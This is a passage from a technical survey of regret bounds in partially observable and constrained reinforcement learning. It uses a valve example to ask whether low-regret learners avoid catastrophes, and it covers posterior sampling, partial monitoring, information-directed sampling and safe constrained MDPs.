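R(K) ≤ Σₖ [Ṽₖ(πₖ) − V(πₖ)].

The regret of an episode is therefore at most the difference between the total reward predicted by the model and the policy's actual average total reward. If rewards in an episode add up to between 0 and H, this difference is at most H × eₖ, where eₖ is the sum of the errors in the model's probabilities for all possible sequences of actions and observations. Bounding the sum of these errors is enough to bound regret.

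A model stays on the list only if it fits the earlier data, so standard results on likelihoods imply that the squared errors of today's model on all earlier policies add up to at most about β. But regret depends on how well today's model predicts today's policy. The proof relates the two errors with an argument about dimensions. A model that predicts every earlier policy well can be badly wrong about a new one only if the new policy leads to beliefs that the earlier ones did not cover, and this can happen in only a limited number of independent directions.

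In a simplified form of the argument, the squares of the errors eₖ add up to at most Dβ, apart from logarithmic factors, where D depends on the size of the problem. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

Σₖ eₖ ≤ √(K × Σₖ eₖ²) ≤ √(K × D × β),

and this is where √K comes from. The revealing condition matters because the proof has to translate errors about observations into errors about hidden states. This means inverting the observation matrix, which can magnify an error by 1/α. The proof does so twice.

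The argument supports part of the view under test. A learner of this kind cannot keep causing catastrophes it did not expect, because each one is a failed prediction and the total number of failed predictions is limited. But the catastrophe itself is often the evidence that corrects the model. The limit on failed predictions also protects people only if it is small, and for these algorithms it is enormous.

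### Posterior sampling and the price of a small α

Tang and colleagues use a simpler method. The learner starts with a probability for each possible model and updates these probabilities after every episode. It then draws one model at random according to the updated probabilities and follows that model's best policy for the next episode. They measure *Bayesian regret*, which is the average regret over the possible models, weighted by their initial probabilities.

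Unlike OMLE, posterior sampling rarely acts on a model that the evidence makes improbable, but it still plans as if the model it has drawn were certainly true. Suppose the learner is 99% sure that a green light means the valve is sound, but would need to be surer to justify opening it at a green light in a single episode. Posterior sampling will usually draw the model in which green always means sound, and open the valve at a green light. In one draw out of a hundred, it will draw the model in which red means sound, and open the valve at a red light, when the valve is almost certainly cracked.

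When the POMDP satisfies the single-step revealing condition, the Bayesian regret is at most about

α⁻² × H^2.5 × S² × A^0.5 × O^1.5 × √((1 + SA/O) × K),

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Reducing α from 1 to 0.1 multiplies the bound by 100, and reducing it to 0.01 multiplies it by 10,000. Because the bound grows with √K, the learner needs 10,000 times as many episodes at α = 0.1, and 100 million times as many at α = 0.01, before the bound on average regret falls to the same level.

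Tang and colleagues test the algorithm on a version of the tiger problem with H = 10, S = 5, A = 3 and O = 5. Putting these sizes into the formula gives the following values. The last column shows when the bound drops below 10K, the largest possible regret if each of the ten steps gives a reward between 0 and 1.

| α | Reliability of a two-colour light with this α | Bound on regret | Episodes before the bound says anything |
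|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 306,000 × √K | about 940 million |
| 0.1 | 55% | 31 million × √K | about 9 trillion |
| 0.01 | 50.5% | 3.1 billion × √K | about 90,000 trillion |

As with the bandit bounds, a larger C does not reduce the number of catastrophes these bounds allow. Until the learner has completed the number of episodes in the last column, the bound allows a catastrophe at every step.

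In the experiments the algorithm did much better than this. Over 20 runs on the tiger problem, with one unknown parameter in the observation probabilities, regret grew roughly with √K and showed no sign of a long useless phase. Average regret also fell on a swimming task with faulty sensors, 40 steps per episode and no prior knowledge of the probabilities. The bound covers the worst case for a given α, and these problems are probably far from it. Some dependence on α is unavoidable, however. Liu and colleagues construct weakly revealing POMDPs in which any learner needs a number of episodes of order 1/(αH) to find even a moderately good policy, unless trying all A^(H−1) action sequences takes fewer.

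The experiments used an approximate planner, which adds to the regret. If the planner's policy falls short of the best one for the drawn model by εₖ in episode k, the regret bound grows by the sum of the εₖ. A constant error makes this sum linear in K. Even a small error can matter when catastrophes are possible. A planner accurate to within a thousandth of C could choose policies that cause a catastrophe in one episode out of a thousand, and more learning would not correct this.

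### Seeing part of the state

If the observations are poor, the learner may be able to look at part of the state directly. *Near-Optimal Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Partial Online State Information* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) describes the state as a list of d components, such as the conditions of d radio channels. At each step the learner chooses some but not all of them and sees their exact values before it acts.

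Shi and colleagues prove that a learner that can check only some of the state's d components at each step gains nothing from the checks in the worst case, even if it can check nine out of ten and choose a different nine at the next step. For any number of checks below d, there are problems in which finding a policy within ε of the best takes on the order of A^(H−1)/ε² episodes. These problems are again combination locks, and any selection of components that the learner can check looks the same in the good state as in the bad one.

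A parity rule can hide danger from a learner that sees nearly all of the state. Suppose a plant has ten switches whose positions change at random at every step. The plant is safe when an even number of switches are on and in danger when an odd number are on. Any nine switches look like nine coin tosses in both cases, so the learner has to see all ten to know anything about the danger.

Shi and colleagues then identify two kinds of problem in which partial information does help. In the first, the learner also receives a noisy signal about the components it did not check that satisfies a revealing condition with its own α. Their version of OMLE then has regret of order √K. If every component has two possible values, the leading factor of the bound is 4 to the power of the number of unchecked components. With ten components, this is 1,024 when the learner checks five and 4 when it checks nine.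 Another factor still grows exponentially with d because the number of states does, and ten such components make 1,024 states.

The second kind needs no noisy signal, but each component has to change independently of the others, which excludes rules like parity. The learner checks m ≥ 2 components, keeps the same selection for a whole episode and may incur a penalty when it changes the selection. The main term of the regret bound is proportional to √(dK/(m − 1)), and the learner changes its selection only about √K(d − 1)/(m − 1) times.

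Both results assume that the reward at each step depends only on the action and on one component that the learner has just checked. This suits radio channels, where a user transmits on a channel it has tested. It fits safety problems less well, because it means an unchecked component cannot cause a loss at that step. An unchecked component can cause a loss later in the first kind of problem, by affecting a component that the learner does check, but not in the second kind, where components change independently.

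### Learning the hidden states afterwards

In some settings, the hidden states are revealed to the learner after each episode ends. Lee and co-authors introduced this assumption in 2023 and called it *hindsight observability*. It holds, for example, when a robot trains in a simulator, because the simulator records the true state. The learner must still act on its observations alone during the episode, but it can use the recorded states to improve its model before the next one.

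This can make learning much safer. Suppose an inspector examines every valve after the episode, including the ones that stayed closed. The learner can then leave the first valve closed, compare the inspector's report with the colour of the light, and know the code from then on. Its total regret is 0.5 instead of 500, and it never risks a catastrophe.

Hindsight doesn't always remove the need for dangerous trials, because it shows which state the environment was in but not what an untried action would have done there. If the learner didn't know what opening a cracked valve does, it could not find out from the inspector's reports.

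Zhang, Chen and Huang (2024), in *Provably Efficient Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Hindsight Observation*, combine this assumption with an objective that gives extra weight to bad outcomes. Instead of the expected total reward of an episode, X, the learner maximises the *entropic risk measure*

J = (1/γ) × ln E[e^(γX)].

A negative γ makes the learner averse to risk, and as γ approaches zero, J approaches the ordinary expected reward. A policy that earns 1 with probability 99% and 0 otherwise has an expected reward of 0.99, but at γ = −10 its J is only about 0.46. A policy that always earns 0.5 would therefore rank higher.

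Regret is now the total difference in J between the best policy and the learner's policies. With high probability, the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues keeps it below about

[(e^(|γ|H) − 1) / (|γ|H)] × H² × √(K × H × S² × O × A),

again without constants and logarithmic factors. There is no α in this bound, because the learner sees the true states after each episode and no longer has to infer them from the observations. The growth with √K is the same as before, but the factor in square brackets grows exponentially with the product of risk aversion and episode length. It is about 1.7 when |γ|H is 1, about 2,200 when it is 10 and about 24 million when it is 20.

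Intuitively, the exponential factor arises because a strongly risk-averse value depends mainly on the rare episodes that go very badly, and a learner needs many episodes to estimate how often those occur. In the example above, an outcome that occurs in one episode out of a hundred lowers the value to 0.46.

Changing the objective in this way makes the benchmark more cautious. The best policy under J avoids some risks that the best policy under expected reward would take, which addresses one of the gaps in ordinary regret. The learning itself does not become equally cautious, because J covers the randomness within an episode when the model is known. The algorithm handles uncertainty about the model with an exploration bonus for states and actions it has rarely encountered, so it can still try something dangerous to learn about it.

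### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly changed the assumptions while keeping the square-root regret rate. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) studies problems where the learner can choose to measure the hidden part of the state. It proves that these problems satisfy a two-step revealing condition with α = 1 if there are finitely many states and the reward depends only on the visible part. The learner can therefore make the environment revealing by measuring. The result bounds the number of episodes needed to find a good policy, but not the regret incurred during those episodes. When states become distinguishable only over several steps, regret may have to grow as K^(2/3), because the learner may have to give up reward to tell them apart.

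*Achieving Õ(√T) Regret in Average-Reward POMDPs with Known Observation Models* (2025) obtains the square-root rate for a single run of T steps without resets, under a single-step revealing condition. It assumes the learner knows the observation probabilities from the start. In the valve example, the learner would then already know the code and have nothing left to learn.

*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) extends optimistic maximum likelihood to environments with an opponent who adapts to the learner, such as an attacker probing a computer network. Ordinary regret is misleading here because the opponent would have behaved differently if the learner had used another policy. The paper therefore uses *policy regret*, which compares the learner's reward with what the best fixed policy would have earned if the opponent had responded to that policy.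 The learner's policy regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes, up to logarithmic factors, and a lower bound shows that this rate is the best possible.

This result also assumes a revealing condition that covers several steps, but it is stricter than the usual one. Differences between models must show up in the next few observations whichever policy the learner follows, so the learner does not have to give up reward to detect them. The opponent must also respond smoothly to changes in the learner's policy.

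Arora's algorithm keeps the same optimistic policy for many episodes in a row so that the opponent's behaviour has time to settle. The maximum number of episodes doubles each time, but a statistical test ends the run early if the data contradict the optimistic model. Arora proves that this test is necessary, because without it the learner could keep a bad policy for a very long time after the evidence indicated that it was bad. The main guarantee assumes that the opponent remembers only a fixed number of recent episodes, and an extension lets the opponent's memory of older episodes fade gradually. If memory is unlimited and need not fade, sublinear policy regret is impossible, since the opponent could punish one early mistake in every later episode.

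## What does it cost to gather information that only later episodes can use?

Most of the square-root bounds above apply to problems where the learner gets evidence while earning reward. When the learner has to give up reward to get evidence, regret is higher, and a learner that values only the current episode may never start learning.

### The valve with inspections

When inspecting the valve reduces the reward by c = 0.2, the inspection is worthwhile for that episode alone, and it also shows the learner the code. The learner can then follow the light from the second episode on, so its total regret is 0.2 and it never bursts a valve.

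At c = 0.7, inspecting the valve and opening it only if it is sound earns 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2 on average in a single episode. A learner that considers only the current episode's reward therefore leaves the valve closed, learns nothing, and faces the same choice in every episode. It never causes a catastrophe, but its regret is K/2. A learner that also considers later episodes' rewards inspects once, and its total regret is 0.7 for any K, which is less than K/2 when there are at least two episodes.

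This is the most favourable case for the view that low regret brings safety. Opening a valve blind adds 500 to the regret, so a learner that minimises regret over many episodes has no reason to do it unless an inspection would add more.

A learner may fail to discover that gathering information would increase its reward within the episode. Xie, Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Explore in POMDPs with Informational Rewards*, give the example of a driver who should check the traffic before choosing a route, and argue that such strategies can be hard to learn from reward alone. Their algorithm adds a bonus during training for observations that help predict the task-relevant parts of the hidden state, and it did much better than earlier methods on tasks that needed complex information-gathering. So exploration within an episode may not come as naturally as Hubinger suggested,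 even when there is an incentive for it. At c = 0.7, the reward of a single episode provides no such incentive.

### When evidence and reward require different actions

After one inspection, the learner knows the valve's code for all later episodes, so the regret from inspecting doesn't grow with K. If each inspection gave only a weak hint, the learner would need many of them, and the number worth making would depend on K. *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proves that regret in some problems of this kind must grow at least as fast as K^(2/3).

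Their result concerns the *multi-step revealing condition*, which allows the learner to identify hidden states from the next w observations instead of just one. The condition uses a matrix with one column for each hidden state. Each column lists the probability, starting from that state, of every sequence of w observations under every sequence of w − 1 actions. The matrix must have an inverse, in a suitable sense, that magnifies errors by at most 1/α.

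Suppose the valve has no light but the learner can still inspect it. A sound valve and a cracked one look the same at first, so the problem doesn't satisfy the single-step condition, but it satisfies the two-step condition because an inspection distinguishes them. The two-step condition requires only that some sequences of actions reveal the state, though, and those sequences may earn very little reward.

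Chen and colleagues build their hard problem around this gap. In a simplified form, it works like this:

1. The learner starts at the root of a tree that it can see. It can wait there for the whole episode and receive (1 + ε)/4, or walk to a leaf and enter a combination lock.
2. One particular action, at one leaf and one time step, leads to a hidden good state with probability ε. Every other way in leads to a bad state.
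3. As in the earlier combination lock, the two states look the same and only one sequence of actions keeps the learner in the good one. At the end, the good state pays 1 with probability 3/4 and the bad state pays 1 with probability 1/4.
4. The learner can instead take a revealing action inside the lock. This gives it one observation that is slightly more likely in one state than in the other, and the episode then ends with a reward of 0.

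If there is no way to reach the good state, waiting at the root is best. If there is a way, the best policy uses it and earns (1 + 2ε)/4. A learner that doesn't know whether a way exists loses about ε/4 in each episode where it chooses wrongly, and about 1/4 each time it takes a revealing action.

A smaller ε reduces the regret from a wrong choice but makes the mistake harder to detect. Even the right entrance leads to the good state only a fraction ε of the time, so the learner needs on the order of 1/ε² revealing actions to notice the difference. Over K episodes, its regret is therefore at least of order 1/ε² if it investigates and εK if it doesn't. The two bounds are equal when ε = K^(−1/3), which makes both K^(2/3). For a million episodes, ε is 0.01 and both bounds are of order 10,000, before factors for the size of the problem.

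With those factors, the lower bound is a constant times

(S × √O × A^w × H / α²)^(1/3) × K^(2/3),

where the rewards in an episode add up to at most 1. The best known upper bound also grows as K^(2/3). A learner achieves it by exploring first and then using the best policy it has found.

The bound takes its K^(2/3) form only for intermediate values of K. With few episodes, it is proportional to K because the learner can't collect enough evidence to be useful. With extremely many episodes, the learner can do better by guessing whole action sequences, as in the earlier lock. For 8 states, 8 observations, 3 actions, 40 steps, w = 2 and α = 0.1, the K^(2/3) form applies from about 800,000 to about 10²⁴ episodes.

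Under the single-step condition, the learner gets informative observations whatever it does, so it can pursue reward and learn about the state at the same time. This makes regret of order √K possible. Chen and colleagues improve the factor in that bound from 1/α² to 1/α and prove that the dependence on α can't be weaker.

They suggest that the square-root rate might also hold for a multi-step condition if every sequence of actions had to reveal the state, but leave this open. They prove it under *strong B-stability*, which limits how far errors in predicting the next few observations can grow by the end of the episode, and counts those errors only for actions that the learner's own policy would take. The policy that earns the reward must therefore also produce the evidence that could correct it. Arora proves that a learner can't improve on the square-root rate even when observations reveal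 the state completely, because it may still have to find the one choice that succeeds slightly more than half the time.

### How many catastrophes does probing cause?

A *probe* is an action the learner takes to gain information. A rough calculation gives the same K^(2/3) rate and shows what happens when probes are dangerous.

Suppose each probe costs c, and after m probes the learner's policy falls short of the best one by about 1/√m per episode, the usual rate at which averages become more accurate. Over K episodes, the total regret is about

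mc + K/√m.

More probes increase the first term and reduce the second. The sum is smallest at m = (K/2c)^(2/3), where it equals about 1.9 × c^(1/3) × K^(2/3).

Now suppose each probe causes a catastrophe with probability p = 0.001 and has no other cost, so c = pC. Suppose also that the errors in later episodes lose a little reward but never cause a catastrophe. For a million episodes, the best choices are as follows.

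| C | Cost per probe | Best number of probes | Expected catastrophes | Loss per later episode | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | about 6,300 | 6.3 | 0.013 | about 19,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | about 63 | 0.063 | 0.13 | about 190,000 |

Making the catastrophe a thousand times worse reduces the expected number of catastrophes a hundredfold. The learner accepts a policy that performs ten times worse in ordinary episodes because gathering better information would now add too much regret. This is close to the learner Clifton described, which stays fairly safe because catastrophes dominate its regret but still gathers some information.

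The result depends heavily on the assumption that later errors cannot cause catastrophes. If they could, both terms of the sum would grow in proportion to C, so neither the best number of probes nor the number of catastrophes would depend on C, as with the general bandit bounds.

The number of episodes, K, matters as much as C, because m depends on their ratio. If C is a million and K is a billion, the learner again makes about 6,300 probes and causes 6.3 catastrophes on average. Each catastrophe is a thousand times worse than in the first row of the table, but the learner can also use the information in a thousand times as many episodes.

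The learner must also know p, C and K in advance and choose m accordingly, but a guarantee of K^(2/3) regret doesn't require this. Suppose the learner makes K^(2/3) = 10,000 probes regardless of C. Its regret still grows at the best possible rate, but it causes 10 catastrophes on average. If C is a million, its regret is about 10 million, more than 50 times what it could have been. A result about the growth rate alone can't distinguish this learner from one that chooses m based on p, C and K.

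### Problems where feedback depends on the action

The tension between earning reward and getting evidence also appears in problems where no hidden state changes over time. *Partial monitoring* is a general theory of such problems. In each round, the learner chooses an action and the environment chooses an outcome. One table gives the loss for each pair of action and outcome, and another gives the signal the learner receives, which may never reveal its losses.

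Suppose, for example, that the valves have no light and the learner doesn't know what share of them is cracked. With C = 1000, opening them is worthwhile if this share is below about one in 1,000. How fast the learner's regret has to grow depends on what it gets to see:

| Class of problem | Growth of regret | For K = 1 million | Version of the valve problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0 | 0 | Opening a sound valve earns nothing, so leaving valves closed is always best |
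| Easy | √K | 1,000 | The learner sees what happens when it opens a valve |
| Hard | K^(2/3) | 10,000 | The learner never sees the result of opening a valve, but can pay to have one tested |
| Hopeless | K | 1,000,000 | The learner never finds out which valves were cracked |

The third column leaves out constants and the effect of C. These four rates are the only ones possible for problems with finitely many actions and outcomes. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Finite Stochastic Partial Monitoring* (2012) describes how they were found. Piccolboni and Schindelhauer showed in 2001 that regret is either linear or at most of order K^(3/4), and Cesa-Bianchi and co-authors later lowered the exponent to 2/3. Bartók and co-authors then identified the four classes, first for problems with two outcomes. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018) completed the classification for all finite problems.

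*On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) explains the difference informally: gathering information adds little regret in easy problems and much more in hard ones. The formal criterion is *local observability*. Roughly, a problem is easy if the learner can compare two competing actions using feedback from actions that might themselves be the best. In a hard problem, it sometimes has to take an action it already knows is worse, such as paying for a test. Chen and colleagues' revealing action is also of this kind, which explains why the same K^(2/3) rate appears in both theories.

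The classification is a poor guide to how much harm the learner does. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring* (2019) points out that it concerns only how regret grows with the number of rounds, and that existing bounds for easy problems contain a constant that can be arbitrarily large. Raising C from 1,000 to a million makes each burst a thousand times as harmful but leaves the valve problem in the same class.

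The easy version of the valve problem is an example of *apple tasting*. The learner sorts good apples from bad ones and finds out whether it was right only about the apples it tastes. *Apple Tasting* (2023) studies the formal version, in which the learner labels each item 0 or 1 and gets feedback only after choosing 1.

Apple tasting fits many safety problems because only the risky choice reveals the answer. For example, a bank learns whether a borrower would have repaid only if it makes the loan. Yet *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) places the problem in the easy class, with regret of order √K. Tasting may already be the right choice, in which case the learner gets the information without added regret. If tasting is only slightly worse than not tasting, each unnecessary taste adds little regret on average. If it is much worse, the learner can find that out from a few tastes.

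When bad outcomes are catastrophes, even the few that a learner needs to see are a problem. Suppose the learner wants to know whether the share of cracked valves is 0.05%, which makes opening them worthwhile at C = 1,000, or 0.2%, which doesn't. After 3,000 openings it expects 1.5 bursts in the first case and 6 in the second, which is barely enough to tell the two apart. At C = 1,000,000, the critical share, below which opening is worthwhile, is about one in a million. Telling half that share from twice that share takes about 3 million openings, and the expected numbers of bursts are again 1.5 and 6. Raising C therefore means the learner needs far more openings, but it doesn't reduce the number of bursts, because bursts are the only evidence of danger. The learner can avoid them only by deciding that K is too small to make learning worthwhile.

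Work on apple tasting often scores a learner by its number of mistakes, so throwing away a good apple counts the same as eating a rotten one. A learner can therefore make a sublinear number of mistakes even if all of them are catastrophes.

*Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) studies a version in which the learner picks the next item from a finite set instead of taking items as they come. It still gets no feedback when it answers 0. A learner facing catastrophes could use the choice of order to start with the items least likely to do harm, then apply what it learned to the others. But the paper still defines success as a total number of mistakes that grows more slowly than the number of items, which doesn't directly reward this caution.

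### Weighing regret against information

Optimistic learners and posterior sampling can fail to use probes that would give them information, because they only choose policies that are best under some model they have not ruled out. In the valve example, the best policy under either code is to follow the light without inspecting, since inspecting is useless once the code is known. These learners therefore guess a code and never inspect, even if the penalty for inspecting is only 0.01.

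*Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) describes the same problem with N buttons. One unknown button gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. An extra button gives at most 1/2, but the exact amount reveals which button gives 1. Optimistic learners and posterior sampling never press the extra button because it can't be the best choice. They try the others one by one, and with 1,000 buttons they make about 500 wrong choices on average. A learner that starts with the extra button loses less than 1 unit of reward in total.

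Russo and Van Roy's method, *information-directed sampling*, takes such indirect information into account. At each decision, it chooses the action, or random mixture of actions, with the lowest value of

(expected regret)² / (expected information about which action is best).

The information is the expected fall in entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. Two equally likely codes have an entropy of 1 bit, so an action that always reveals the code yields 1 bit. At c = 0.7, the ratios in the valve example are as follows.

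| What the learner does in the episode | Expected regret | Information | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspects, then opens the valve if it is sound | 0.7 | 1 bit | 0.49 |
| Guesses a code and follows the light | 250.25 | 0.5 bit | about 125,000 |
| Opens the valve whatever the light shows | 500 | 1 bit | 250,000 |
| Leaves the valve closed | 0.5 | 0 | infinite |

The learner inspects at once. Leaving the valve closed has lower regret in this episode, but it yields no information, so the learner would face the same loss again.

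When probes add a lot of regret, information-directed sampling mixes them with other actions. At c = 10.5, the ratio is lowest if the learner inspects with probability 5% in each episode and otherwise leaves the valve closed. It waits 19 episodes on average before it inspects, which adds 9.5 to its regret, and the inspection then adds another 10.5. If many episodes remain, it is better to inspect immediately and avoid the 9.5. But the method doesn't take the number of remaining episodes into account, so it spreads the risk of incurring regret for information it may never use.

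The same rule recovers the K^(2/3) rate. If the learner's policy still loses δ per episode and a probe adds regret c, much larger than δ, the ratio is lowest when the learner probes with probability about δ/c. Probes then add as much regret, on average, as the learner's remaining errors. If δ shrinks as 1/√m after m probes, the learner makes about (3K/2c)^(2/3) probes in K episodes. This is roughly twice the best number for a known K, and regret is about 40% higher than with that number. In the calculation with dangerous probes, the learner would cause about 13 catastrophes on average when C is 1,000 and 0.13 when C is a million. It probes less when C is larger, as a careful learner should, but keeps making dangerous probes for as long as it runs.

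If the ratio never exceeds Γ, the expected regret of each episode is at most √(Γ × information gained). The learner's total information gain can't exceed its initial entropy E, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its regret over K episodes is at most √(Γ × K × E). In hard problems the ratio has no useful fixed limit, but *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) shows that information-directed sampling still achieves the right growth rate for regret in every class of a broad family of partial monitoring problems.

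Information-directed sampling also avoids a mistake that the *knowledge gradient* can make. The knowledge gradient is an earlier method that values an observation by how much it improves the very next decision. Suppose the valve's inspections are right only 85% of the time and the learner can make one per episode. One report isn't enough to justify opening the valve, so the knowledge gradient gives it no value. The learner never makes the first inspection, and its regret is K/2. Information-directed sampling values the report because it reduces uncertainty about the code, even though the learner needs several more before it can act.

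The other mistake is to give up reward for irrelevant information. Russo and Van Roy consider a learner that gets a bonus for everything it learns about the environment. In their example, a shop can display as many products as it likes, so displaying all of them is always best, but the learner hides its customers' favourites to find out what they like next best. A learner with such a bonus might crash a car to learn about crashes, as in Hubinger's example, even if the answer would never change how it drove. Information-directed sampling counts only information about which action is best.

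The learner will still take a dangerous action if it has no other way to learn. In the valve example without inspections, the ratio is lowest when the learner opens a valve blind in about one episode in 1,000. With C at a million, the rate falls to about one in a million, but the learner will still open a valve given enough episodes.

Applying the method to episodes with many steps is difficult because the number of possible policies is enormous. Diaz (2022), in *Information-directed policy sampling for episodic Bayesian Markov decision processes*, makes the problem manageable by assuming a finite list of M candidate models and considering only the policies that are optimal for one of them. For POMDPs with H steps, and with rewards that vary by at most 1 per step, she proves that average regret over the candidate models is at most

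H × √(K × M × E),

where E is the entropy of the learner's initial beliefs about the models. The bound needs no revealing condition. It doesn't contradict the K^(2/3) result, because the number of candidate models in Chen and colleagues' hard problem grows exponentially with H.

In Diaz's experiments, which used visible states, her algorithm usually had lower regret than posterior sampling. In one pricing problem, its average regret after 60 episodes was 8.4, compared with 17.9 for posterior sampling. But restricting the choice of policies excludes pure probes. In the valve example, the algorithm can choose only between the two policies that follow the light, one for each code. It therefore opens a valve on a guess, although for 0.7 it could have learned the code from an inspection.

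## What does a safe policy known in advance guarantee?

The learners discussed so far treat a catastrophe as a very large loss of reward, so risking one may still be worthwhile if enough episodes remain. Many researchers instead put a separate limit on harm. The learner then maximises reward only among policies that stay within the limit, and it usually starts from a *safe policy*, which its designers already know meets the limit.

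### The constrained problem

U(π) is again a policy's ordinary reward, and p(π) now stands for its expected harm of any kind, including catastrophes. The constrained problem is to

maximise U(π) subject to p(π) ≤ τ,

where τ is the harm budget for one episode. When the learner can see the state, this is called a *constrained Markov decision process*. Regret is now the sum of U* − Uₖ over all episodes, where U* is the highest ordinary reward of any policy within the budget.

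The cost C no longer appears, so regret bounds don't grow as catastrophes get worse. But regret no longer measures catastrophes either, so we need a separate guarantee on harm. A policy that exceeds the budget may even earn more than U*, which makes its regret negative.

In 2020, Efroni and co-authors gave algorithms whose regret and total excess harm both grow with √K, where K is the number of episodes. Over a million episodes, that allows on the order of 1,000 units of harm above the budget, ignoring constant factors.

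### Starting from a safe policy

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, reduce the excess harm to zero. Their algorithm, OptPess-LP, needs a policy π₀ whose expected harm p₀ is known and strictly below τ. In each episode it does the following:

1. Use all past episodes to estimate the transition probabilities and the reward and harm of each action in each state.
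2. Add a margin to every harm estimate and a larger margin to every reward estimate. Both shrink as 1/√n, where n is the number of times the learner has tried that action in that state.
3. Compute the safe policy's harm from these raised estimates. If it is at least halfway from p₀ to τ, follow the safe policy.
4. Otherwise, take all policies whose raised harm estimate is at most τ, and follow the one with the highest raised reward estimate. A linear program finds it.

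The algorithm is therefore pessimistic about harm and optimistic about reward. At first the margins are so wide that even the safe policy looks dangerous, and the learner uses it only because its designers say it is safe. As the margins shrink, the learner can try policies that differ slightly from the safe one, and the data from these allow it to try policies that differ more.

The learner may be barred from using the best policy for a long time, which would normally make an optimistic regret proof fail. The proof instead uses a mixture that follows the best policy with some small probability and the safe policy otherwise. The learner is allowed to use this mixture early on, and the large reward margin makes the mixture's estimated value at least as high as the best policy's true value.

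With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the learner uses is within the budget. If τ − p₀ is at most 1, regret is at most about

[H³ / (τ − p₀)] × √(S³AK) + H⁵S³A / (τ − p₀)²,

without constants and logarithmic factors. Like other high-probability bounds, this one doesn't cover the remaining cases, but a small δ is cheap here, because the margins depend only on the square root of its logarithm.

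The gap τ − p₀ matters much more. It determines how accurately the learner must measure the safe policy's harm before trying anything else, and that measurement may take on the order of H⁴S³A/(τ − p₀)² episodes. For H = 10, S = 5 and A = 3, that is 375 million episodes when the gap is 0.1 and 3.75 trillion when it is 0.001. Since harm can't be negative, the gap is at most τ, so a strict budget always means a small gap.

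*Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tightens the margins and reduces the main term to H^2.5 × √(S²AK) / (τ − p₀) by tracking how much the estimated values vary, instead of assuming the largest possible variation as earlier work did. In the example above, the main term falls by a factor of about 7. The dependence on H is the best possible when the gap τ − p₀ is proportional to H, the largest harm an episode can cause. A gap that large may suit a budget for fuel or wear, but a budget for catastrophes would normally be a small fraction of one catastrophe per episode.

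### The valve under a harm budget

The valve problem without inspections fits this model even though the valve's condition is hidden, because the colour of the light can serve as the state. Leaving the valve closed is a safe policy with p₀ = 0. Suppose the budget is τ = 0.001 catastrophes per episode.

Opening the valve only when the light is green causes a catastrophe with probability 0 or 1/2, depending on the code, so a learner that doesn't know the code can't rely on this policy. The learner can instead open the valve with probability 0.002 whatever the colour, which gives an expected harm of exactly 0.001 under both codes.

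The learner first opens the valve after about 500 episodes on average, and it loses about 250 in reward while it waits. That opening has a one-half chance of bursting the valve. No episode exceeds the budget, so the learner has zero violation in the theorem's sense. But if it runs long enough, its chance of causing a catastrophe is one half, the same as for a learner that opens the valve blind in the first episode.

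Tightening the budget delays the opening but doesn't make it safer. At τ = 0.000001, the learner waits about 500,000 episodes and loses about 250,000 in reward, and the opening still bursts the valve half the time. A budget does limit the expected number of catastrophes over K episodes to τK, so a small enough τ protects people for a fixed period. To keep the chance of a burst below 1% over 10,000 episodes, τ must be about one in a million, which leaves the learner only about a 2% chance of finding out the code in that time.

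With τ = 0, the learner stays closed forever and its regret is K/2. OptPess-LP doesn't cover this case because no policy's harm is strictly below zero.

OptPess-LP itself would be much more cautious than the learner described here. With K at 10 billion, δ at 5% and τ at 0.001, its formulas imply that it would keep the valve closed for about 2.2 billion episodes. It would need that many to confirm from its own data that closed valves are harmless, even though its designers supplied that information at the start.

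### When nobody knows which policy is safe

A safe policy may exist without anyone knowing what it is. For this case, Liu, Zhou and colleagues give a second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, which needs only p₀, a level of harm that some policy is known to achieve. It follows the policy that maximizes estimated reward minus a penalty weight times estimated harm. The weight then rises if the estimated harm plus a safety margin exceeds τ, and falls otherwise. The margin shrinks roughly as 1/√k, where k is the episode number.

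The penalty on harm plays the same role as C in the view under test, except that the algorithm adjusts it until the harm fits the budget. The learner exceeds the budget while the algorithm is still adjusting the penalty. Regret still grows with √K, and total excess harm stays below a bound that does not depend on K. But this bound is roughly H times the number of episodes in the waiting period above. For the same example with a gap of 0.1, it is several billion units of excess harm.

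Another problem is that the theorem uses the sum of pₖ − τ over all episodes, so caution in one episode can offset excess harm in another. In the valve example with τ = 0.001, a learner could open the valve blind with probability 1 in one episode and offset this by leaving it closed in the next 499.

Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) point out in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that such a learner can have zero regret and zero total violation while being unsafe in every second episode. Methods that use an adjustable penalty for harm tend to behave this way. Suppose a cautious policy earns 0 and does no harm, while a bold one earns 1 and has an expected harm of 0.002. With τ = 0.001, the best policy within the budget picks each with equal probability and earns 0.5. The bold policy scores higher when the penalty per unit of harm is below 500, and the cautious one scores higher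 when it is above 500. Each bold episode raises the penalty and each cautious one lowers it, so the learner keeps alternating. Its average reward is 0.5 and its average harm is 0.001, the same as for the best policy.

Müller and colleagues therefore use *strong regret*, which counts only the positive parts:

Σₖ max(U* − Uₖ, 0) for reward, and Σₖ max(pₖ − τ, 0) for harm.

*Weak regret* is the version that allows cancellation. For the alternating learner, both weak regrets stay near zero, while both strong regrets grow linearly with K.

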